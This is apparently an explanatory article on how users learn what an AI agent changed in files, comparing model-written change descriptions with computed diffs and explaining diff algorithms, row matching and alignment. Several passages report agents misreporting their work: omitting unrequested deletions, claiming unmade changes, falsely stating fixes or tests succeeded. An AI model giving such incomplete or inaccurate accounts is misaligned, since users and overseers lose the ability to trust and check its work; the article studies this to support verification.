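# Model-written change descriptions and computed diffs: how to tell a non-technical user what an AI agent changed

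## What are the two ways of telling a user what an agent changed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can open, edit and save files instead of only writing replies. Ordinary office programs now include such agents. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Excel, has a setting called "Allow editing" that lets it build formulas, apply formatting and create content directly in the workbook. This setting is the default for many users. A person can ask for something, look away, and come back to a changed file.

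A language model can describe the changes in a few sentences, or an ordinary program can compare the old and new versions of the file and produce a list of differences, called a diff. The description is easier to read, but it can leave out a change or get one wrong. A diff is complete for the data it compares, but it can run to hundreds of entries, and it shows old and new values without explaining what they mean to the user.

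Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that the problem is worse in spreadsheets than in program code. A running application is separate from the code that produced it, whereas an agent's decisions in a spreadsheet become values or formulas in cells that the user owns and has to answer for.

### A budget with four changes

Suppose someone asks an agent to change Catering to 2,050 in their event budget and update the total. Here is the budget before and after the agent's work, with each difference labeled.

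| Line | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 2,400 | 2,400 | none |
| Catering | 1,850 | 2,050 | c1: modified |
| Insurance | 310 | (line gone) | c2: removed |
| Printing | 220 | 200 | c3: modified |
| Total | 4,780 | 4,650 | c4: modified |

The agent then reports that it updated catering, recalculated the total and checked the other lines.

The requested edit alone would have given a total of 4,980. The actual total is 330 lower because the insurance line (310) is gone and printing has dropped by 20. The user asked for neither change. A user who checks the arithmetic will find no error, since the three remaining lines add up to 4,650, and the agent did recalculate the total. But the message mentions only two of the four changes and omits the two that the user had no reason to expect.

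The list of four changes includes every change in table order, but it doesn't mark c2 as the one the user most needs to see. This hardly matters with only four entries.

### States, diffs and records

The *before state* is the saved content of a document, table or record just before the agent's work, and the *after state* is the saved content just after it. Neither state includes the steps the agent took. If the agent had deleted the catering line and retyped it with the new figure, both states would still match the table above. Research on text revision uses the same pair. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of that field, defines a document-level revision as two versions of a document and allows a single revision to contain many separate edits.

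A *computed diff* is the list of differences that a program finds between the before state and the after state. The program is deterministic, so the same two files always produce the same list. Each entry is a *change record*, with an identifier, a type (added, removed or modified), a location, and the old and new values. For example, c1 is a modification in the amount column of the catering row, from 1,850 to 2,050, while c2 has an old value and no new one. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), a study of how scientists revise their papers, represents every edit as a pair of new text and old text, with one side left empty for an addition or a deletion.

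Working systems store similar information, though the details depend on the kind of file. For *Metag* (2026), a dataset about peer review, a program compares the submitted PDF of a paper with a later version. It tags each edit as an insertion, a deletion or a replacement, and records the old and new wording, the surrounding text, the page numbers and the position of the words on the page. *ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide editor that gives every element of a presentation a permanent identifier. After an agent has edited the slides, the program matches elements by that identifier, labels the differences Added, Removed or Modified, and lists reordered slides separately. Programs like these can make mistakes when deciding which parts of two versions match.

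Excel has a pane that lists recent edits, which looks like a computed diff but is a log. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry gives who made the change, where, when and what it was, along with the cell's previous value. Excel records these edits as it tracks them and does not compare two saved states. If someone sets Catering to 2,000 and then to 2,050, a log can hold two entries where a computed diff has one. A log also misses edits made through features it does not track, while a comparison of the two states would still find them.

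Against all this stands the *written description*: a plain-language account of what changed, composed by a language model.

### An older pairing

People put prose next to diffs long before there were AI agents. *The Source Code Control System* (Rochkind, 1975) described a tool at Bell Laboratories that automatically recorded who had changed a program, when, on which lines, and what the change was. It could not record why, so it required the programmer to type in a reason. Rochkind liked reasons such as "Trouble Report 5576; change SUM header" but sometimes found "Another bug" or "Tried again". Programmers still write a short commit message for each set of changes they save.

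Wikipedia has the same arrangement for people who are not programmers. An editor who changes an article can leave an edit summary, briefly saying what the edit does and perhaps why, and the site shows it beside a computed diff. *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) notes that moderators see the summary first and use it to help decide whether to accept an edit, although the quality of these summaries varies a good deal. In both cases a person writes the prose and a program computes the diff, so a reader who doubts the prose can open the diff, but an agent's closing message in a chat window may come without one.

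### Where the words come from

Two written descriptions can look identical on the screen and rest on completely different information. There are three sources to tell apart.

An agent can tell the user what it remembers doing. It composes this *self-report* from its own record or memory of the task, including the request, its plan and the results of its actions, without comparing the two states. The message about the budget is a self-report. Most research on self-reports concerns agents that write software. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) treat the agent's final message to the user as the self-report and compare it with a log of the agent's actions kept by the surrounding software. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe that the report often becomes the main account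 of what happened, because developers hand over a task and return to the report without having followed each step. Other agents that pick up the work later may also depend on it. A self-report can miss side effects. For example, if the agent rewrote the whole budget table to change one cell and lost the insurance line in the process, its record may contain no event that corresponds to the loss.

A model can also read the before and after versions side by side, find the differences itself and describe them. It need not be the model that did the editing, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of the task. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests half of this job, noticing what has been removed. In one of its prompts, the model gets a sequence of numbers and a recitation of it that may lack some of them, and has to list only the missing numbers. In another, it gets the complete set of changed lines from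 a software project and a second set that may lack some of those lines. For the budget, a user could paste in both tables and ask what is different. Comparing five lines is a small task, but comparing two versions of a contract or of a sheet with thousands of rows is a much larger one.

The remaining source is a computed diff. A program compares the versions, and the model puts the resulting list of changes into words. Šakota and colleagues did this for Wikipedia edits because a diff is much shorter than two full versions of an article and leaves out unchanged text. They also told the model to explain only what the edit did, since the reason for an edit is often too hard to infer from the diff. Ruan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a complete list of the sentence edits in each of 42 papers, an average of 33 per paper, and asked for a coherent summary. The list included labels for each edit's type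 and purpose and the titles of the sections involved.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) also turned computed differences into sentences, to produce clear instructions for a test of agents that format Word documents. Ding, Park and colleagues computed the differences between two states of an object, such as a picture or a heading, and translated Word's internal codes into readable names, so that fill type 3 became "Gradient". They then had GPT-5.5 rewrite the list as sentences and shorten them in a second pass. These sentences tell an agent what to do, while a description tells a user what happened, but both can be written from a diff in the same way. Translating the codes into names made the diff more readable without a language model.

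Copilot in Excel is close to this last arrangement. A user can ask what changes Copilot has made to a workbook, and Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* explains that the answer covers only changes in the workbook's history. That history goes back up to 365 days and may lack edits from unsupported versions or untracked features. So Copilot describes even its own edits from a log that Excel keeps, which the user can also open.

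It matters which source a study used, because the same omission can have different causes. Suppose a description of the budget doesn't mention insurance. If it is a self-report, the agent may have had no information that the line was gone. If a model wrote it from both tables, the model may have missed the deletion. If a model wrote it from the computed diff, c2 was in its input and it left the record out anyway, perhaps to keep the description short. The user sees the same omission in each case, but the remedies differ, and an error rate measured on self-reports tells us little about how often a model given the diff would make errors.

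### Omissions, misdescriptions and phantom changes

An *omission* is a real change that the written description does not mention. The agent's message about the budget has two omissions, c2 and c3. A change counts regardless of its importance, so the 20 cut from printing and the lost insurance line are both omissions, whether or not the user needs to hear about both.

A *misdescription* is a statement about a change that gets its content, size, place or effect wrong. "Catering went up by 250" would be one, since it went up by 200. Errors about effect are harder to spot because the change itself can be real. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. But the routine that the code relied on discarded every database command because each one began with a comment,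 and the user got the same errors after a restart. A diff would have shown the added code, but not whether it created the tables.

A *phantom change* is a change that the description claims but the agent never made, such as a contingency line that the agent says it added to the budget but didn't. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) use a similar name, "Phantom Changes", for claims of unimplemented changes in the descriptions that agents attach to proposed code changes. Their category "Scope Understated" is similar to omission but covers only significant changes, so somebody has to judge which changes are significant before counting cases.

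Other studies use familiar words differently. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of an agent's logged *actions* that no claim in the report refers to, and they count reading a file as an action. If an agent opens the budget three times, changes one cell and reports that change, its omission is 75 percent by their measure, but it has omitted nothing by the definition used here. Yang and colleagues count "unfaithful" claims, meaning false or unsupported statements about the agent's own actions and results. Their count includes a false statement that a test succeeded, even though that statement isn't about a change. It doesn't include a change that the report merely leaves out, because leaving it out isn't a false claim.

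The agent's remaining claim, that it "checked the other lines", is not a phantom change, because checking a line does not change it. The computed diff cannot confirm or refute the claim, since reading a cell leaves no trace in the after state. Someone would have to look in the log of the agent's actions to see whether it read those cells. But most readers would take the claim to mean that the other lines are unchanged, and the diff contradicts that, because one of the three other lines is gone and another has a new figure.

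## How is a diff computed, and what can it miss or get wrong?

A program that compares two versions of a document usually works in three steps. It first cuts each version into units, such as paragraphs, sentences or words, then matches old units to new ones, and finally lists the differences between matched units. Lan and colleagues call these steps segmentation, version alignment and differencing, and they warn that a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

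Ruan and colleagues found that standard sentence-splitting software could mistake the dot inside a number for a full stop and cut the sentence in two. If the new version of the sentence had no such dot, the next step had to match one whole sentence with two fragments. They combined two splitters, preferred the result with fewer and longer sentences, and had a linguist correct the remaining errors.

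The *granularity* of a diff is the size of the units it compares, and it affects how many changes the diff shows. In the 314 pairs of papers that Ruan and colleagues studied, the same revisions amount to 11,648 edits counted by sentence, 5,064 by paragraph and 2,008 by section. Smaller units aren't always better. A character-by-character diff of the budget would correctly show the new catering figure as a 1 changed to a 2 and an 8 changed to a 0, but that is harder to read than the old and new figures.

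### The longest common subsequence

Suppose an agent changes a line in a contract from "Payment is due within 30 days" to "Payment is normally due within 45 days". A *subsequence* is what remains of a sequence after you remove some items and keep the rest in order. The *longest common subsequence* is the longest one that both versions contain, here "Payment is due within days". The program keeps those words and marks every other old word ("30") as deleted and every other new word ("normally" and "45") as inserted.

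| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Payment | is | | due | within | 30 | | days |
| After | Payment | is | normally | due | within | | 45 | days |
| Edit | keep | keep | insert | keep | keep | delete | insert | keep |

If the old version has N words, the new version has M and their common subsequence has L, the program deletes N − L words and inserts M − L. That makes N + M − 2L edits, which here is 6 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 3. Many tools then combine an adjacent deletion and insertion into one substitution. The user would get one change record for adding "normally" and another for changing 30 to 45.

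A program can find the words that two versions of a short sentence have in common by filling in a grid with one cell for every pair of an old word and a new word, 42 cells in this case. Comparing two files of 10,000 lines each, line by line, would need 100 million cells. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes a way to skip most of the grid when the two versions are similar.

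The old words run along the top of the grid and the new words run down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a word and is possible only where the old and new words are the same. Every route from the top left corner to the bottom right corner describes a way to turn the old version into the new one, and the route with the fewest rightward and downward steps gives the shortest list of edits. Computer scientists already knew that finding the longest common subsequence and finding the shortest list of edits were equivalent problems. Myers showed that both amount to finding a shortest path through this grid.

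Myers's algorithm finds how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and so on. In the contract line, it gets past "Payment is" with no edits. One edit, inserting "normally", takes it through "due within". A second edit can either remove "30" or insert "45", and a third does the other. The word "days" then matches without another edit, which completes the route. At each stage, the program stores only the furthest point it has reached on each diagonal of the grid.

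The "ND" in the title refers to the worst-case running time, which grows with the combined length of the two versions (N) multiplied by the number of edits (D). D is usually small, because people mostly compare versions that differ in a few places. On a 1980s computer, a version of the method took under two minutes to compare two sequences of 1.5 million bytes that were more than 500 edits apart. A new implementation of diff, the Unix comparison program, used the basic algorithm. Myers notes that an older method could still be faster when two files had nothing in common.

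There can be more than one shortest list of edits. If "Venue, Catering" becomes "Catering, Venue", the longest common subsequence has one item, which can be either. A program may keep Catering and show Venue as deleted from the top and added at the bottom, or it may keep Venue and show Catering as deleted from the bottom and added at the top. Both options take two edits, so the program picks one by a fixed rule, and its choice isn't evidence of which line the agent moved.

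### Matching the rows of a table

The simplest way to compare two tables is by position, row 1 with row 1 and row 2 with row 2. This works until someone adds or removes a row. Here is the event budget again.

| Row | Before | After | Reported by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venue, 2,400 | Venue, 2,400 | no change |
| 2 | Catering, 1,850 | Catering, 2,050 | amount modified |
| 3 | Insurance, 310 | Printing, 200 | name and amount modified |
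| 4 | Printing, 220 | Total, 4,650 | name and amount modified |
| 5 | Total, 4,780 | (empty) | row removed |

This diff shows Insurance changed to Printing, Printing changed to Total, and the old Total deleted. In a sheet with a thousand rows, one deletion near the top could make almost every row below it look modified. *Information and Data Quality in Spreadsheets* (2008) suggests comparing the sheets as they are and manually inserting rows or columns wherever they need realigning.

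A program can avoid the problem by matching rows on a *key*, a value that identifies a row wherever it sits, such as the name of a budget line or an invoice number. MetaCPAN's *diff spreadsheets* documents a tool that does this. It first runs a diff on the identifying columns alone, then compares the other columns of the rows that match. In the budget, the new version has four of the original five names and no new ones, so the only deletion is Insurance. Comparing the amounts then shows that Printing went from 220 to 200. With Catering and Total included, the result is exactly the four changes that were made, c1 to c4.

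Sometimes the key needs more than one column. If the event runs for two days and has a catering line for each, the key has to include both the name and the day. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024), which scores tables written by models against correct ones, pairs two rows only if every part of such a composite key matches. If there is no usable key, a program can look for the longest common subsequence of rows. A function called tablediff, described in the journal Vector, does this and leaves an empty row opposite each insertion or deletion.

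Matching lines by a key, such as a name, can also misreport a change. If the agent had renamed Printing to "Flyers", the diff would show one line removed and another added. Databases reduce this risk with a *primary key*, an identifier for each record that normally stays the same when the record's other contents change. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests AI agents in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program saves every database table before and after a task and classes the differences as added, deleted or modified records. A record counts as modified if it has the same primary key in both versions but different contents.

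Pysklo and colleagues fail an agent if the diff contains any change the task did not call for, except in fields they chose to ignore. An agent that updated the catering figure but also deleted the insurance line would fail under this rule, though it would pass a test that checked only for the requested change.

Spreadsheets add a complication because some cells hold formulas. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (2014) reproduces output from an Excel comparison tool that labels changed formulas, entered values and calculated values separately. If the budget's total were a formula, c4 would be a calculated change caused by the other three. The label helps a lot in a large financial model, where one new input can change thousands of cells.

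### Comparing structured documents as trees

A report contains sections, which contain paragraphs and tables, which contain rows and cells. Computer scientists call this nested structure a *tree* and each part of it a *node*. A tree comparison matches the nodes of the old document with those of the new one and lists the added, removed and modified nodes. Because it tracks each node's position in the tree, it can report that a cell changed in the budget table of section 3, where a plain text comparison might give only a line number. *Identifying change patterns in software history* (2013) reports that research on tree comparison dates to the 1970s and that interest grew with XML and HTML, the formats used for many documents and web pages.

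Matching is easiest when each node has a permanent identifier, as in the slide editor that Jang and colleagues built. *Spork* (2022) describes a method for merging versions of Java programs that can use stored identifiers or have another program compute the matches. One of several ways to compute matches is to start with the most certain ones. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), a survey, describes an algorithm for XML documents that first pairs the largest parts that are identical in both versions.

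The program also has to handle order correctly. Reordering two clauses of a contract may matter, but listing the email address before the phone number in a contact record changes nothing. JSON, a common format for records, mixes ordered lists with unordered fields. *JEDI* (2022) shows that adapting the standard measure of distance between trees to JSON gives an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Programs can use shortcuts instead, but these may return a longer list of changes than necessary. *SAT-DIFF* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids such shortcuts for program code by turning the comparison into a logic problem for a solver. It guarantees a correct and minimal list of basic edits, then merges them into a shorter list for people to read.

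### Differences that should not count

If an agent edits a recipe and changes 200 g of flour to 0.2 kg, the text is different but the amount is the same. A program that converts both values to grams before comparing them, a step called *normalisation*, reports no change. Programs can also normalise date formats, spacing and capital letters. Pysklo and colleagues set their program to ignore fields such as the time of the last update, which would otherwise appear as a change after nearly every edit.

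Formulas need normalising as well. If someone inserts a row near the top of a sheet, a formula that read B7+C7 may now read B8+C8, though it still adds the two cells to its left. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) handles this by storing the cell references in formulas as relative positions, such as "two cells to the left". It also groups neighbouring cells with the same formula into one block, so a column of 500 copied formulas need not produce 500 entries.

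Free text is harder to compare because no conversion table covers every way of saying the same thing. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one the correct actions would have produced. For 104 tasks that involve writing Chinese text, the program normalises 24 named text fields before it compares the structure, and a language model judges the wording separately. The wording check is not strictly a computed diff, because it relies on a model's judgment.

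Too little normalisation fills a diff with trivial changes. If a program replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones when it saves a document, half the paragraphs can look edited, and the lost insurance line is then one entry among two hundred. Too much normalisation hides real changes. In the Excel comparison described above, one cell displays 10 but contains 9.75. A diff of the displayed numbers would miss a change from 9.75 to 10.2, since both round to 10. Normalising units would hide the switch to 0.2 kg, which would be a mistake worth reporting if the user had asked for every quantity in grams. No rule is right for every user, so a tool should let people find out which differences it ignores.

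### What a correct diff guarantees

A correct diff lists every difference in its input, at the chosen granularity. In the contract line, each old word is either kept or deleted, and each new word either matches an identical old word or counts as an insertion, so the diff accounts for every word. Applying the edits to the before state produces the after state exactly, and a tool can check this every time.

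This guarantee holds even when the diff pairs the wrong rows. Comparing the budget by position produced a misleading list of changes, but the list was complete, and applying it to the old table would still produce the new one. If somebody turned that list into prose, a sentence such as "Insurance is now called Printing and costs 200" would agree with the diff but leave the user believing something false about the budget.

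People are most likely to forget that the guarantee covers only the data the diff received. *Information and Data Quality in Spreadsheets* also describes comparing two sheets by subtracting one from the other. Subtraction works only on numbers, so a change to a supplier's name would not show up. Comparing the text of two Word files misses a deleted image, and matching table rows by key may miss a change in their order. MetaCPAN's documentation tells users to turn off sorting if row order matters to them.

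Some effects of an agent's work are never recorded in the saved state, so a diff of that state misses them. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copied services, reasoning that the agent cannot observe them and the test doesn't need them. That is reasonable for a test, but notifications can matter to the people who receive them. An agent might move a calendar event by mistake, which sends an email to thirty guests, and then move it back. The states before and after can be identical, in which case the diff is correctly empty even though the guests have an email with the wrong time.

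### Moved and rewritten text

The longest common subsequence has to keep items in order, so a plain text diff can't show that text has moved. If an agent moves the payment clause from page 2 to page 5, the diff shows the clause deleted in one place and inserted in another. This is mostly a nuisance when the wording stays the same. It becomes a real problem if the agent also changed 30 days to 45, because the new number is inside a long block marked as new, and the user has to compare the two blocks word by word to find it.

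Researchers have worked on detecting moved text for decades. Myers cites a 1984 paper by Tichy on comparing texts with "block moves". *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) lists several tree methods for program code that report moves as a separate kind of edit. But a tool that reports moves needs a rule for how much a passage can change and still count as moved.

A program also has to decide which old sentence, if any, a rewritten sentence matches. Identical sentences are easy to match, but for the rest the program has to estimate similarity, so the alignment is no longer exact. Ruan and colleagues report both the rules and the accuracy of their algorithm. It first removes all identical paragraphs and sentences. Then it scores each remaining new sentence against each remaining old one on several measures from 0 to 100, some for similar spelling and one for similar meaning.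 A pair becomes a candidate if it is the best match on some measure with a score above 85 and scores above 40 on all the others. If several candidates tie, the program picks the one at the most similar point in the paper. It counts unmatched new sentences as additions and unmatched old ones as deletions.

Human annotators checked the algorithm's results on scientists' ordinary revisions and found it 95 percent accurate. The papers averaged 37 sentence edits, so an even error rate would mean about two errors per paper. When the algorithm matched two sentences, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it missed 8 percent of the true matches. Its usual mistake was therefore to report a rewritten sentence as one deletion and one addition.

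Human annotators who could scroll through both papers agreed perfectly on which sentences belonged together, although they started from the algorithm's suggestions, which probably helped. Ruan and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 2, which reached an accuracy of 0.97 and found 99 percent of the true matches. They recommend starting with the algorithm, which takes less compute, and giving the model only the sentences left unmatched. A model used this way can pair the wrong sentences, but no change will be lost as long as an ordinary program then compares the paired sentences word by word.

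Other results suggest that 0.95 is toward the good end of the range. *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of revised scientific papers, used an alignment program whose developers had reported a score of 99 percent, but a manual check on the revised papers gave 89.7 percent. In *arXivEdits*, Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) trained a model on sentence pairs matched by hand. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches that are found. A much simpler method, comparing the sets of words in each sentence, scored 90.1.

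All of these figures come from people revising their own papers, who usually make mild changes. Among papers with just two versions, Jiang and colleagues found that the median paper had changed 19 percent of its sentences. Only 3.7 percent of papers were almost completely rewritten. An agent asked to "make this clearer" may well change every sentence, leaving few old sentences similar enough to a new one to be matched. The diff is still complete, but in practice it shows the whole old document struck out and the whole new one underlined.

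### Aligning by meaning

Even when two sentences are correctly matched, a plain diff can divide the changes between them badly. In an example from Lan and colleagues, an author replaced "went on to conduct" with "performed". A reader would see two edits, one cutting "went on to" and the other replacing "conduct" with "performed". A diff based on the longest common subsequence checks only whether words are identical, so it deletes the whole phrase and treats "performed" as an unrelated insertion.

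*Semantic span alignment* tries to recover the edits as a reader would see them. A trained model links words and phrases in the old sentence to those with a similar meaning in the new one. Linked phrases that differ become substitutions, and unlinked ones become deletions or insertions. Jiang and colleagues tested four variants on 200 revised sentences with hand-marked edits. The variants had F1 scores between 87 and 88, compared with 75.3 for latexdiff, which relies on string matching. Substitutions made up 59 percent of latexdiff's edits and averaged nearly five words. With the new methods, they made up 40 to 44 percent and were two or three words long. Shorter edits are easier to describe one at a time, which matters if a prose description has to refer to each one.

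With a score of 88, the model still draws some boundaries differently from people, who don't always agree with each other either. Jiang and colleagues accepted more than one way of dividing the edits for 16 percent of the sentence pairs they used for tuning and testing. A link between two phrases also doesn't mean that they are interchangeable. Lan and colleagues treat "simulations" and "experiments" as equivalent in their example, so a model is right to link them. But learning that the experiments were really simulations would matter to a scientist, so the program should still list the substitution, however similar the model rates the two words.

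### Meaning and reasons

The diff of the contract line counts one edit for "normally" and two for the change from 30 to 45. The count doesn't reflect that a lawyer might worry more about "normally", since it could turn a fixed deadline into a usual practice. The diff also leaves the reader to work out that the money may now arrive fifteen days later, and to check whether another clause still refers to 30 days.

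What a change means can depend on text far from it. Ruan and colleagues describe authors who rename their method throughout a paper. Someone who reads only one old sentence and its replacement might think the paper now discusses a different method. Comparing the two full versions makes it clear that only the name changed.

The reason for a change is even harder to work out, because the two states may not contain it. Researchers have trained models to guess why an author made an edit, using only broad labels such as fixing grammar or updating content. Jiang and colleagues' best model chose the correct label out of four 84.4 percent of the time. When the *CASIMIR* project ran that classifier on its own collection and checked the results by hand, the figure was 80.6 percent. Ruan and colleagues' annotators, who had agreed perfectly on which sentences matched, agreed less well on labels for the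 edits, scoring 0.78 where 1 is perfect. An agent may have written 45 because the user asked for it, because another contract in the same folder had that figure, or by mistake, and the change record would be the same in all three cases.

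## What does plain language give a reader that a diff does not?

A written description can include consequences that the reader would have to work out from a diff. For the edited contract line, it could mention that the late-fee clause is still based on 30 days. Nobody edited that clause, so no change record contains it, and a language model would need the whole contract as well as the diff to give this warning.

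Prose can also explain scattered edits by stating their shared purpose. Suppose an agent moves an event from Saturday to Sunday and therefore changes the date on the invitation, the listed opening hours of the venue and the listed time of the last train. A program can group edits that look alike, such as forty replacements of one supplier's name, but these three look different. A reader who is told that the event has moved to Sunday understands all three, and may also notice that the caterer's delivery is still booked for Saturday.

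Descriptions can also use the reader's own words. A diff might show that cell D14 changed from 0.20 to 0.21, while a description could give the same change as a rise in the tax rate on the catering quote from 20 to 21 percent.

A prose summary can still be poorly organized. Ruan and colleagues compared GPT-4's summaries of revised papers with summaries written by people, which averaged 19 sentences and 346 words to cover about 33 edits. GPT-4 covered more edits per sentence, 2.36 against 1.74, but the bigger difference was in the order. The human summaries all followed the sections of the paper, while GPT-4 arranged 72.5 percent of its summaries by type of edit, usually with additions and deletions first, and 17.5 percent by section. Grouping edits by type resembles a sorted diff and makes a summary harder to follow alongside the document.

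### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

A plain diff shows a corrected comma and a corrected dose in the same way. Researchers who study revision separate *surface edits*, such as spelling or grammar fixes, from edits that change meaning. Lan and colleagues trace this distinction to studies of writers in 1980 and 1981.

For every 100 sentences in the original papers, Ruan and colleagues counted an average of 18.45 sentence edits, of which only 11.18 changed a fact, a piece of evidence or a claim. Roughly two edits in five changed none of these. Heavily edited papers often had few changes of substance, which suggests that their authors were mostly fixing the language. The proportions for an agent will depend on the task. Proofreading should not change the meaning, so if an agent corrects two hundred commas and changes the meaning of one sentence, the user most needs to hear about that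 sentence.

Some of this sorting needs no language model. In the same papers, authors never added or deleted a whole sentence just to polish the language, so a program could reasonably list added and deleted sentences first. Modified sentences are harder to sort, because a grammar fix and a changed result are both modifications. Ruan and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, to choose the purpose of each edit from five options. It was right 70 percent of the time, and a common mistake was to label a factual change as an improvement in clarity. This mistake is serious because a reader who sees "minor wording changes" will probably skip them.

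The boundary between surface edits and changes of meaning isn't completely settled either. Ruan and colleagues count clarity edits as surface edits, but in a scheme that Lan and colleagues describe as common, simplification, including the removal of redundant text, is a change of meaning.

An experiment with 86 university students suggests that this kind of sorting can help. In *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021), the students wrote an essay, revised it after expert feedback, and then used one of four versions of a program to review their changes and revise again. According to *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), the plainest version showed only the changed sentences. Another marked each changed sentence as surface or content. The other two gave detailed purposes, such as "evidence" or "fluency", either for whole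 sentences or for parts of sentences.

Students found the plain version easier to use, but they said detailed labels on whole sentences helped them most, and those labels also improved the essays most. Labeling smaller pieces of text brought no further benefit. The conditions favored the labels, though, because a person corrected the program's mistakes before the students saw them, and the students were looking at their own edits, which they already understood. Someone looking at an agent's edits needs the labels more and is less able to spot a wrong one.

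### What changed and why

The most detailed evidence on what people put into change descriptions comes from Wikipedia. Šakota and colleagues took 100 edits to the English edition from August 2023, 25 each from anonymous editors, newcomers, editors with some experience and veterans with over 1,000 edits. They left out edits by bots, reversals of earlier edits and the 46 percent of that month's edits that had no summary. Two of the researchers judged every summary. In the table, the lower figure is the share of summaries for which both answered yes, and the higher is the share for which at least one did.

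| Judgment | Share of the 100 edits |
|---|---|
| The editor described what changed | 75–86% |
| The editor explained why | 26–46% |
| The summary was vague or misleading | 23–46% |
| A model could describe what changed from the diff alone | 96–99% |
| A model could explain why from the diff alone | 8–28% |

In the poor summaries, editors typically wrote a word like "updated" without saying what they had updated, or mentioned only part of the edit. Few looked like attempts to deceive. Anonymous editors wrote vague or partial summaries most often, in 40 to 64 percent of their summaries, compared with 12 to 32 percent for veterans. So a model could write better summaries than many people by saying specifically what changed.

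The last two rows are predictions about models, not test results. The researchers also found reasons hard to judge. Their agreement on the last row was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Šakota and colleagues then tested models by having three master's students in computer science look at the diffs of 99 edits and pick the best and worst of four summaries for each. The original editor wrote one summary and GPT-4 wrote another. The other two came from versions of a model small enough for Wikipedia to run, one trained on editors' summaries and the other on summaries by GPT-3.5.

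The students chose GPT-4's summaries as best most often and as worst least often. The small model trained on GPT-3.5's output did about as well as the editors, ranking higher on 22 of the 46 edits where their ranks differed. The version trained on real editors' summaries came last, perhaps because so many of those summaries are vague.

The researchers examined 150 of the summaries more closely and found that GPT-4's winning summaries tended to have different strengths from the editors'. Among GPT-4's winning summaries, 92 percent described the edit correctly and completely and 36 percent gave a correct reason for it, compared with 65 and 70 percent of the editors'. This is partly because GPT-4 was told to describe only what had changed. GPT-4's summaries that were neither best nor worst were much less reliable, and 12 percent of them gave a wrong reason.

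One Wikipedia editor expanded the introduction to an article and explained that this was "Per feedback given in GA review", meaning the review for "good article" status. GPT-4's description of the edit listed three people whose professional details the editor had added, one more than the editor mentioned. It did not mention the review, because the review wasn't in the diff.

Current models are far better than GPT-4, but they can't reliably recover a reason that is missing from their input. Sometimes a model can infer the reason from the diff alone. For example, GPT-4 summarized one edit as the removal of "unnecessary quotation marks" around a name, which both describes the edit and explains it.

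An agent reporting on its own changes can use the request and its record of the task to give reasons for them. Those reasons may be the most valuable thing prose adds, but the user can't check them against the diff. Suppose the agent reports that it cut printing to 200 because the supplier had sent a lower quote. The diff shows the cut, but to confirm the reason, the user would have to find the quote, and even a real quote wouldn't prove that the agent had relied on it.

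A plausible reason can also make an unrequested change look deliberate. "Removed insurance, which the venue now covers" might reassure someone who would have been alarmed to see only the deleted line. Putting the change and the reason in separate sentences helps the user confirm the change without assuming the reason is confirmed too.

### How much detail to give

*Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (Tang, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines summaries of existing code, not of changes, but it raises the same problem of choosing a level of detail. Ten graduate students and five professional developers modified programs built with tools that most of them didn't know well. They could select code, get a summary of one to three sentences, and edit the summary to tell a model what the code should do instead. They could also write an instruction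 directly.

Participants rated the summaries more helpful than direct instructions for understanding the code, with median scores of 6 and 4. Some picked up technical terms from a summary and reused them in their requests. Similarly, a description that names the insurance line could make it easier for a budget user to ask for it back.

When a summary was too general, participants couldn't tell where their edit belonged. One wanted the summary split into smaller parts that explained what specific lines did. Very detailed summaries fragmented the work. If a summary mentioned the same thing several times and the developer changed only one mention, the others became inconsistent with it. Tang and colleagues had decided from early trials to keep the summaries short, and participants asked for a brief version that they could expand. They also disliked the wording changing each time they generated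 a summary, because it made real changes harder to spot.

A description of changes can likewise be too general or too detailed. "Updated several figures in the budget" would not lead anyone to the printing line. A separate sentence for each of 500 changed cells would be longer than the diff and no easier to use.

### Reading marked-up text

Plain language would matter less if everyone could comfortably read a marked-up document, with deleted words struck out and new ones underlined. This format is known as tracked changes in Word and as a redline among lawyers. There seem to be few studies of how well lay readers understand it, and the closest research mostly records what people like.

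*Living Literature Reviews* (2021) asked 22 people, most of them academics in communication or computer science, how they wanted to read a review article that had changed since publication. Eighty-six percent preferred an interactive version, with highlighted passages and pop-up notes, over one that showed only the original or only the latest text. *ReforMe* (2026) describes a 12-person study of an AI document editor in which one participant called the visual diffs "probably the best" feature.

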